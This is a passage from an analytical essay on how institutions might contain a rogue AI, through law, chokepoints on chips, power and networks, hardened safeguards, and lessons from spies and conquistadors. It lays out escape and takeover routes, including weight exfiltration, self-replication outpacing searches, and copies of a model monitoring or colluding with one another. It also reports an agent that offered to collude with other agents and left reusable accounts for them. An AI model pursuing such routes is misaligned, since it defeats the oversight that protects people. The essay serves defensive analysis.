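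The proposal could also make a rogue AI easier to contain. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and O'Keefe and colleagues regard that possibility as an important protection against dictatorship. Law-following AI agents could likewise refuse to help a rogue AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the government's AI agents might refuse to deal with any agent that could not show it was law-following. Many agents would then refuse to do business with a rogue AI and would obey a court order to freeze its account.

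The main weakness of legally requiring developers to build obedient systems is that a rogue AI is one whose developers have already failed to make it behave as they intended. The requirement doesn't give them a method for doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues say that agents will not follow the law by default. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour, but he expects testing to become less reliable with more capable systems. Such systems may recognise tests, or break the law in ways that testers can't detect.

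An agent could also obey the letter of the law and still do great harm. Kolt cites a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier in which somebody gives an AI all the world's financial information and laws and tells it to maximise profit legally. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, adds that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when billions of agents do them quickly. Lawmakers could close the loopholes they found, but they would work much more slowly than the agents.

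Many laws also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and nobody is sure how to apply those ideas to software. O'Keefe and colleagues think this problem is manageable. An agent that never makes a false statement to get somebody's property can't commit that kind of fraud, whatever is or isn't going on in its mind. I find this convincing for fraud, but less so for offences where the purpose of an act determines whether it is legal. Buying a large amount of fertiliser is normal for a farmer but may be a crime for somebody planning to make a bomb.

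Agents would also need a way to settle unclear cases. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having them predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude the agent's ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence, since otherwise a sufficiently capable agent could conclude that nearly anything was legal. They also worry that one judge would have too much power if a single ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. These are still open questions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable".

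### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace. They want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI with property would have something a court could take away, but their main argument concerns what an AI would gain from continued trade.

They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. As an invented example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A side that attacks therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack and each gets 1.

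Now suppose contracts let the two sides trade. People might provide computing power, for example, in return for a cure for a disease. If trade is worth an extra 2 to each side as long as both keep the peace, then peace is worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. This incentive comes from the prospect of a very large number of ordinary deals. No single contract could guarantee peace, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue.

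They reject the simpler idea of giving AI systems only a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more capable. The right would also benefit one side at the other's expense, whereas trade can benefit both.

Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still gets more by attacking (1 rather than 0), so each would have to trust the other not to attack. The result also depends on how much the AI could gain by force. If it could take everything people own while losing little, a successful attack might be worth 10 rather than 4, and trade worth an extra 2 would not prevent it. The proposal would therefore work best against an AI that was strong enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to win easily.

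Salib and Goldstein think that people could remain useful trading partners for longer than many expect. Even if AI systems became better than people at everything, they might still leave some work to people so that they could do more valuable things. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery. This argument shows that some trade would be worthwhile, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would prefer buying their work to taking the land and electricity they use.

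Chesterman opposes legal personality for AI, at least for now. He fears that developers would use it to escape blame, leaving victims to sue an artificial person that might own nothing. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AI systems would own property, which answers part of this objection but creates a problem for containment. An AI with a lawful bank account could buy computing power and hire people openly, and the authorities would need legal grounds to stop it. Kolt compares AI systems to corporations, which have often used their legal rights and wealth to influence the laws that govern them.

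Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not remove the danger. Their proposal may be more useful for AI systems still deciding whether to cooperate than for one already fighting its developers. Granting the rights too early would weaken the defender's control over systems it could otherwise have contained, but waiting until an AI could take what it wanted would leave people with little to offer it.

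### When AI makes and enforces the law

So far people have used the law to govern AI, but AI systems are beginning to help write and apply it. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that some American federal judges have used it to help research and write opinions. He expects AI agents to take on more of this work, and to enforce laws as well.

AI enforcement could make deterrence much stronger. Software that could check every transaction might raise the chance of detection to nearly 100 per cent for many offences. The evidence Nagin reviewed suggests that this would deter people much more than longer sentences. Kolt is wary of such "perfect enforcement" because it could make unjust laws impossible to resist and would give great power to the companies or governments running it.

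Kolt also foresees a conflict of interest if AI agents help write the rules that apply to them. An agent might, for example, draft lenient cryptocurrency rules that would make it easier for that agent or others to move money. It could do this without seizing power, since a busy official might ask it for a first draft and change very little. Anthropic has already listed several Claude models as authors of the document that guides Claude's behaviour, although the document is not a law and the company's staff also wrote it.

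Even if no agent had such a motive, the law could become too complicated for people to use against an AI. Kolt worries that agents might produce rules faster than people could learn them, or justify decisions with reasoning people couldn't follow. A judge who can't follow a warrant application has to refuse it or trust the software that prepared it.

Most of these agents would probably run on a few models, so they might share blind spots. If one model prepared the application for a court order, advised the judge and handled the order at the bank, a single fault could affect all three stages.

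## Control of infrastructure and supplies

The authorities can sometimes stop people they can't find or arrest by cutting off something those people need. A drug laboratory can't work without certain chemicals, for example, and an online shop can't take card payments without a bank. A service or supply is a chokepoint if an adversary needs it and few parties control it. The defender can use a chokepoint without understanding the adversary's plans, so it might work even against a much better planner. However, a clever adversary may also be good at finding substitutes.

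### How a chokepoint works

To use a chokepoint, the defender works out what the adversary can't do without and who controls it, then compels or persuades those parties to withhold it. The defender then has to watch for substitutes, because the adversary will start looking for them immediately.

Booters are websites that flood a victim's internet connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt school exams and gamers who want to knock opponents offline. Many booters took payment through PayPal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that their revenue fell significantly after PayPal closed their accounts in 2017. But the booters switched to cryptocurrency, and PayPal could no longer cut off their payments.

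Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why chokepoints exist even in networks that look decentralised. Networks that carry money or information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can see what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny somebody access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, many of which penalised foreign companies even if they had no presence in America. The sanctions had force largely because those companies relied on a financial network in which the United States has a major role.

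A state also needs laws that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can both gather information from the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers and cut other countries off from it. On the internet, the American government can make companies hand over information, but it has no institutions through which it could demand that another country be cut off.

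Officials often have to choose between watching a suspect's activity and blocking it. If they freeze his bank account, they will learn nothing more from it. In 2017 the police managed to do both. After the authorities seized AlphaBay, an online drug market, many of its customers moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that the Dutch police were already monitoring its server.

### Taking down attack-for-hire websites

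Vu and colleagues measured what happened when the police seized booters' web addresses, which booters needed more than PayPal. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American companies had registered 43 of the 49, and Namecheap alone had registered 40, so the police could redirect nearly all the visitors with the help of a few businesses. In May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost addresses in December. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the booters, so they had unusually good data but were not outsiders.

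Many of the sites recovered quickly. Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 came back at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 hit in May came back, typically within two days. The nine that the police hit twice got faster at setting up a new site, and after the May seizures they typically had one running within an hour of registering a new address. Booters also came to rely less on American companies, which had registered 88 per cent of the addresses seized in December and 69 per cent of those seized in May.

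Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an earlier operation, in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 booter addresses. One of those booters had registered a spare address in June and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the spare was on a list of the world's million most popular websites.

The seizures did much more to drive away the booters' customers. Sites that returned after the December seizures got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. But new booters and those the police had not seized could still sell attacks. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of that fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The May seizures had little measurable effect on attacks. Two major booters survived both rounds. By the industry's own figures, they accounted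 for more than half of all attacks.

If attacks fall by 30 per cent for six weeks and then return to normal, the operation has prevented about 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks. If they recover steadily over the six weeks, it has prevented only half as many. To keep attacks down by 30 per cent, the police would have to repeat the operation at least every six weeks without it becoming less effective, and the May results suggest that it would become less effective.

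Repeated operations seemed to discourage people. Nearly half the booters hit in December never returned. At least one operator told customers the business had become too risky, and another put his source code up for sale. Members of a popular hacking forum were also more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. Vu and colleagues think such operations can make booters harder to find and run, even though committed operators will carry on.

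These results probably overstate how well the same method would work against a rogue AI. Most booter customers had little technical skill. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy that hid the visitor's location, and none came through Tor, the best-known tool for anonymous browsing. Many operators recovered from losing their addresses in less than a day, but visits fell sharply because these customers didn't follow the booters to their new addresses. Copies of an AI system could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance where to meet if they lost contact. An AI might also be harder to deter, since it can't go to prison.

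### Following stolen money

Cryptocurrency helped booters get around PayPal, but it also leaves a record that investigators can follow for years. Bitcoin transactions appear on a public ledger that identifies owners only by strings of characters. To connect the money with a person, investigators need another source, such as an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

In August 2016 a hacker stole nearly 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about $70 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. He left most of it untouched and moved the rest through thousands of small transactions, accounts in false names and the AlphaBay drug market. Investigators followed some of the coins to accounts belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein and his wife, Heather Morgan. They got a warrant to search Lichtenstein's online storage, where they found an encrypted file. In January 2022 they decrypted it and found the keys to the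 wallets. They seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, by then worth about $3.6 billion. Lichtenstein later admitted the theft, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

Lichtenstein was skilled enough to rob a large exchange, but he had to keep the money hidden every time he spent some of it. Investigators could return to the same ledger whenever they got a new clue. Dutch police used a similar method on a smaller scale, according to Vu and colleagues. When Hansa's operators moved its server to Lithuania, the police found it again through a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs.

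The Bitfinex investigation recovered nearly four fifths of the coins but took more than five years. That would be much too slow against a rogue AI that needed the money for only a few weeks of computing. Tracing also doesn't help much if nobody can reach the thief. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week, but it could not order the North Korean government to give the money back.

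### What a rogue AI would need

A rogue AI would need chips, electricity and a network connection, and probably money to pay for them. Few supplies are as concentrated as new AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments working together could stop almost all production.

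Stopping production would do little to an AI that had just escaped, however, because it could use chips already installed, which last for years. A few cloud computing companies own a large share of these chips and could check more carefully who their customers are, but universities, smaller businesses and private individuals own many others. An AI would also need far fewer chips to survive than to improve itself. Training one of the strongest models takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together, but many large models can run on a single server with eight.

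A large data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, so it is easy to find and its supplier can disconnect it. The operator also has to turn off the batteries and diesel generators that would otherwise keep it running. But a server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four kettles, which nobody would notice in an office building.

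If the data centres are in another country, its government might refuse to disconnect them or might not believe the warning. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay published by the American research organisation RAND, discusses a proposal for states to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

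An internet provider can easily disconnect any one computer, but disconnecting all the computers an AI might use would be hard for anyone. Money is what an AI could most easily do without. If it were good enough at hacking, it could steal computing power, which would leave no record of payment.

All these supplies are easier to control when someone needs a lot of them. Chokepoints would therefore be better at keeping a rogue AI small, or stopping it from training a more capable successor, than at eliminating it. That would help if the danger came mainly from the number of copies, but not if a few copies could do irreparable damage.

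### An AI that copies itself

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is part of the reason governments have thought about an AI that spreads across many computers. Its 2024 analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, is one of those that describe an AI using the internet to copy itself around the world and coordinate its copies.

To do this, an AI system would first have to get hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and send them to a computer that its developer doesn't control. It would then need to rent or steal more computers and replace copies as people found them.

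A good place to slow this process is at the beginning, where the developer can limit outgoing traffic. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second and about three months at 1 megabit a second. The limit works just as well against a very intelligent system, unless the system can remove it, compress the weights a great deal or find another way out. But the limit also slows legitimate work that sends large amounts of data.

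This chokepoint doesn't exist for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. These models have become much more capable since 2024. If one turned out to be dangerous, its developer could remove it from its own website but could not take back copies on other people's computers. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a report by Palisade Research in which AI models copied themselves to other machines without human help. The report shows only that models can copy themselves in a test, which is much easier than surviving while thousands of people search for them.

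Whether a search succeeds depends on how quickly the copies multiply. Suppose their number doubles every d days, and every T days defenders find and remove a fraction f of them. The number of copies falls over time only if

(1 − f) × 2^(T/d) < 1

If each search finds 90 per cent of the copies, defenders have to finish a search before the copies double about 3.3 times to keep their number from growing. That means searching the whole internet at least every three weeks if the copies double weekly, or every three days if they double daily. Finding 99 per cent of the copies would give defenders only twice as long. The copies that survive each search are also likely to be better hidden, so later searches will probably find a smaller share.

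Cloud companies could use the developer's copy of the weights to look for matching files or patterns of activity, although the AI could encrypt its files. The AI would also need suitable computers, which are far less common than ordinary laptops, and its growth would slow as it ran out of them.

Ordinary malicious software is a discouraging precedent, though. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and contacted certain web addresses for instructions. Defenders took control of those addresses, but Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years later. The worm's later versions could also pass updates directly between infected machines. A copy of an advanced AI system might not need instructions at all, because it could make its own plans.

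### Three last resorts

If a rogue AI had already spread across the world, governments might have to consider much more drastic measures. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a crisis exercise they ran at RAND on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and worldwide, and found none of them dependable.

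One way to disable computers over a wide area is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, which can produce damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a metal-clad building without windows cuts the field about tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The strong part of the field also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

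The pulses might do more damage to electricity grids than to computers, so people could suffer more than the AI. Vermeer points out that an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover while people struggled without power or communications. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Another possibility is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers doing this by disrupting how networks find routes to one another. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and if all the large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, the American government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic systems might also detect and reverse the change.

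Shutting down the directory of internet names would eventually cut people off from most websites, but it might barely affect an AI. The directory converts names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. It looks like a better chokepoint because just 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But many other servers keep temporary copies of the directory, so most names would continue to work for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed and connect without the names.

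Governments could also cut the internet's physical connections. There are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel through satellites, private networks and smaller exchanges. The disruption would make it harder for an AI to copy itself, because its weights are large, but its existing copies could still coordinate through short messages, which need very little bandwidth.

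None of these shutdowns would remove the AI from computers it already occupied. People would have to find and delete its copies without using the internet, while banks, hospitals and power companies were also struggling to operate without it.

Vermeer is slightly more hopeful about fighting the AI with specialised software. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there and use up the processing power the AI needed. He also considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter/killer could run in large data centres with their owners' permission, while its target might be limited to computers it could steal. This could be a large advantage, since AI systems often perform better with more computing power.

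Nobody has built either tool, and both could get out of control. People could limit what a hunter/killer AI can do, but the limits might prevent it from beating an opponent that has none. Vermeer considers fitting the vermin with a switch to turn them off after the crisis, but warns that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

His conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread almost everywhere. He deliberately left out measures such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to particular data centres, which he notes would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was. His study is therefore little evidence against using control of infrastructure to contain an AI at an early stage. It mainly shows that institutions could lose much of this advantage in the time it takes an AI to spread.

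### Safeguards that don't depend on outthinking the AI

People could make infrastructure harder for an AI to attack instead of taking it away from the AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest building defences on limits that even a superintelligence could not overcome. These include limits on computation, on what anybody can learn from a given piece of information, and on what software can do in the physical world.

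They illustrate the idea with Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that it doesn't leak radio signals, and use encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, combining the message with a secret random key of the same length that they use only once. If AIvan intercepts five encrypted letters, they could mean NORTH or SOUTH. A different key produces each word, and both keys are equally likely, so greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan choose between them.

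AIvan could instead try to persuade Alice or Bob to reveal the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion often fails and that the attempt might expose the AI. An organisation can also require several people to approve an important action. If an AI has an independent one in ten chance of persuading each of four people, its chance of persuading all four is one in 10,000. But a convincing forged order from their manager might persuade all four at once, so each would need a separate way to check it.

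Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that these defences, even if imperfect, would deny an AI some opportunities, delay it and expose what it is doing, so that people have time to respond. This is a reasonable standard, since a bank vault also only has to resist a burglar until the police arrive.

The limits on what a superhuman AI could do are more convincing than the systems people would build on them. Human attackers have already defeated some of the same safeguards. In about 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, even though the plant kept their controls off the internet. The worm probably got in on a USB drive. The one-time pad is mathematically unbreakable only if its users choose a truly random key, keep it secret and never reuse it. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read many Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had reused some of its keys.

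Protecting a message is also easier than protecting a power station. Alice and Bob need only keep a secret, but the station has to act on instructions from its engineers. An AI that imitated an engineer well enough could cause damage without breaking any mathematical limit. The station's designers can reduce the danger with physical safety devices that no software can override, such as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. The AI might still be able to shut the station down, but causing an explosion would be harder.

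This work would have to happen in a great many places. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, many of them run by small towns with little money for security. Replacing old equipment in all of them would take years, and an AI could look for the systems that had not finished. Meanwhile, companies are connecting more equipment to the internet and giving AI systems more access to that equipment.

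AI developers can act sooner than the tens of thousands of water systems because there are far fewer of them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that governments help protect model weights from theft. Protecting the weights means changing security at perhaps a few dozen companies, but it comes too late for models whose weights are already public.

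## Prior position, and how insiders and recruits undo it

A town can fit safety valves to its waterworks years before anyone attacks, and the attacker then has to deal with them. Police forces and governments have a similar head start over nearly everyone they contain. This advantage works best against outsiders, and helps much less against a spy who already has a pass to the building or a newcomer whom the locals decide to support. An AI system could act as an insider, because it starts out on its developer's own computers, and could also win supporters, because it can talk to a great many people.

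### What the incumbent gains

The incumbent, meaning whoever is already in charge, writes the rules. A bank can require two signatures on large transfers, so a thief has to get round that rule. The incumbent also controls the site, so a homeowner can light the garden and bolt the safe to the floor before a burglar arrives. It can limit what the adversary knows, as a prison governor does by keeping the guards' rota secret. Other people also depend on the incumbent. Shops and hospitals rely on the state's courts, roads and currency, so most of them would suffer if it were overthrown, and they will often help it without being ordered to.

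An incumbent can have all these benefits without being smarter than its adversary. The Soviet Union imprisoned many of its best engineers and still got them to design its aircraft.

### Engineers in prison

From 1930 the Soviet secret police ran prison laboratories (sharashkas), where arrested scientists and engineers worked on weapons and machinery. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted experts trained before the revolution but needed their experience, so they accused them of sabotage and put them to work in custody. Under a secret order of May 1930, officials had to give these prisoners the books, materials and equipment they needed, but keep the work on police premises. The police even arrested some specialists, such as geologists, because the camps could use their skills, according to research by the historian Asif Siddiqi summarised in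 David-Fox's *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016).

Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, was a prisoner when he worked on the Tu-2, which became one of the best medium bombers of the war. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, was imprisoned with him and worked alongside him. According to HistoryNet, interrogators had broken Korolev's jaw, and he had lost all his teeth to scurvy in Siberia before the police moved him to the sharashka.

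The guards could not have checked Tupolev's calculations, but they had other ways to control him. Prisoners in a sharashka had enough food and did no hard labour, and the police could take away both privileges by sending them back to an ordinary camp. According to HistoryNet's review of a memoir by Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber, the prisoners never knew when or whether they would go free, so they had a reason to keep impressing their captors. After Germany invaded in 1941, many probably wanted to help win the war anyway. Tupolev was far more able than his guards in his own field, but not more able than the whole Soviet state, which could test his aircraft by flying them and have other engineers look over his drawings.

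Some of this would work on an AI system. A developer can keep the system on site and test what it produces. But tests reveal much more about some products than others. A badly designed bomber may crash on its first flight, while a hidden flaw in software may do nothing for years. The secret police had this problem too when they forced about 19 leading specialists in plague and tularaemia to work on biological weapons in a former convent, because a guard had no simple way to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. Threats and rewards are also less reliable with an AI system, because nobody knows what it would want or fear.

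### Secrets at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied more on controlling information. At its peak it had about 130,000 workers, most of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, a practice called compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs without knowing that their machines were separating uranium. In one trial they produced more than a team of physicists did, partly because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

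Compartments protect secrets even if the project can't tell who the spies are. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. If everyone can see everything, the chance that at least one spy sees any given secret is 63 per cent. If the project divides its staff into 20 groups of 50 and keeps each secret within one group, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

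Secrecy also caused trouble. Workers at Oak Ridge stored enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them about the risk. Los Alamos had to send physicists, including Richard Feynman, to explain it. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss their work across departments, since they could not design the bomb otherwise.

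Klaus Fuchs, one of these scientists, was a German communist who had fled to Britain and had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British team and worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, which he described in detail to a Soviet courier. The fences and guards did not stop him because he had a pass. Codebreakers reading old Soviet messages found clues that led to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb closely based on the American design. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, had independently passed information from Los Alamos, and nobody ever prosecuted him.

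The Soviet Union would have built a bomb without either of them, perhaps a year or two later. But the case shows how hard it is to get expert work from people without telling them what it is for. Groves could keep the operators at Oak Ridge from learning the purpose of their machines, but the people designing the bomb had to know what they were building. Developers who want an AI system to do their most difficult research would have the same problem.

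### How long spies last

Some of the most damaging spies have been experts whom security services employed to find spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He betrayed at least ten agents whom the Soviet authorities then executed, and he passed two lie detector tests. Although he earned a government salary, he paid cash for a house costing more than half a million dollars.

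Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied, with breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. At one point the FBI had him review its evidence about possible traitors, so he was in effect looking for himself. He also searched FBI computer records to see whether he was under investigation. The FBI identified him only after it bought his file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) gives figures for less famous cases, using a database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre that the US Defense Department set up after the arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had spied for nearly two decades.

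| Began spying | Stopped before passing anything | Less than 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Among the people in Herbig's figures who passed secrets, 40 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second lasted at least five years. The overall fall in long careers, which she calls heartening, is therefore less encouraging, because the improvement in the 1980s came from stopping more beginners. Many of the beginners were young servicemen who wanted money and tried to sell secrets, often by approaching an embassy that the FBI was watching.

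The share with long careers falls to 25 per cent in the last group, but some of this fall is probably an illusion. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone still undetected is missing from the list. The last group also includes more leakers and people who broke export laws, who may have needed to act only once.

Spies seem to be easiest to catch when they look for a buyer, but an AI insider might not need one. Fuchs had to meet a courier because only a government could build a bomb from his notes, whereas an AI system could try to copy its own weights without outside help.

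An insider doesn't need much official access either. In Herbig's last group, 44 per cent held no current security clearance. In an earlier case, Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a company that transcribed secret testimony to Congress. While tearing up papers for disposal, he set aside a stack of classified pages and took it home. A developer who lets an AI agent tidy old files may similarly give it more information than anyone intended.

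### An AI system starts inside

Before Fuchs could do any harm at Los Alamos, he had to pass British vetting, which the Americans relied on instead of doing their own. An AI system doesn't have to pass vetting to get into the institution, because its developer creates it there. The developer then gives it code to write, documents to read and often other AI systems to supervise.

The developer does have powers over this insider that Groves lacked over Fuchs. It can record every command, run the same test on thousands of copies and remove a permission in seconds. It can also leave documents about its security out of the model's training. However, much research on how to monitor AI systems is public, and a developer that wants a model to help with security has to tell it how the security works. If one copy of a model monitors another, the developer may be repeating the FBI's mistake of asking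 Hanssen to help find a mole when he was the mole.

Compartments are also weaker against copies of one model. In the calculation about spies, each person's chance of being disloyal is independent of everyone else's. If all 1,000 staff were copies of one disloyal model, every compartment would have a spy in it. The copies might also find ways to pool what they knew. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July in which an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nobody had set up a channel between these agents, but they all had access to the open internet.

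### Small armies with local allies

Spies usually undermine an incumbent in secret, but its subjects and neighbours can also side openly with a newcomer. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the capital of the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. In the same period Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports that let Portugal dominate much of the Indian Ocean trade.

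Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* uses these conquests to argue that a modest lead in technology and strategy can be enough for a takeover if the newcomer exploits divisions among the locals. He is disputing a common argument about AI, which holds that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined, so a takeover would need either a superpower behind it or extremely fast growth. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

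In both American cases, the newcomers used the incumbent's authority against it. Atahualpa's subjects were used to obeying him, so Pizarro could give them orders through his captive. They filled a room with gold for Atahualpa's ransom, but Pizarro had him killed anyway. An AI system that controlled what a president or chief executive read and signed might be able to use that person's authority in the same way, without having any of its own.

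One reply is that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma. An epidemic had probably also killed Atahualpa's father, and his death led to the civil war that divided the Inca empire just before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers, correctly, that disease did not help Afonso, but Afonso also conquered much less than the Spanish did. He took ports and left the large inland states alone, and when Portuguese ships fought a Chinese fleet in 1521, they lost.

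Other critics give the credit to local allies. Indigenous allies made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army, and many came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The allies saw themselves as fighting their own war with some useful foreigners. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his argument, because it shows how quickly a small group can acquire a large army. The two readings are compatible, since the Spaniards could not have won alone, but Spain ended up ruling both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans.

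Weapons also mattered. Kokotajlo ranked steel armour and horses above guns in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of what he expected to learn from further reading. He thought guns were useful mainly for surprise, and he gave the full ranking only a 20 per cent chance of being right. If armour and horses decided the outcome, the lesson for AI is mostly about technology, and an AI confined to computers would still have to get somebody to build its weapons.

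Famous conquests are a biased sample, as captured criminals are, except that here we remember the people who succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of the expedition survived. The famous conquests show that a small force can defeat a large state, but not how often. They are also weak evidence about intelligence, since there is no reason to think that Cortés was cleverer than Moctezuma.

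The most likely allies of a rogue AI would be people who hoped to use it against somebody else. A government that was losing a war might accept its help, as Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés. The Tlaxcalans could not have known what Spain had done in the Caribbean. Modern governments have had far more warning, but one that expected to lose without the AI might take the risk anyway.

### Winning people over

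An AI with no desperate government to approach would have to find individuals willing to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions, tested how persuasive AI systems are. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each persuader's effect relative to a chat with an AI about something unrelated.

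The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. After two further sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI in that experiment. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

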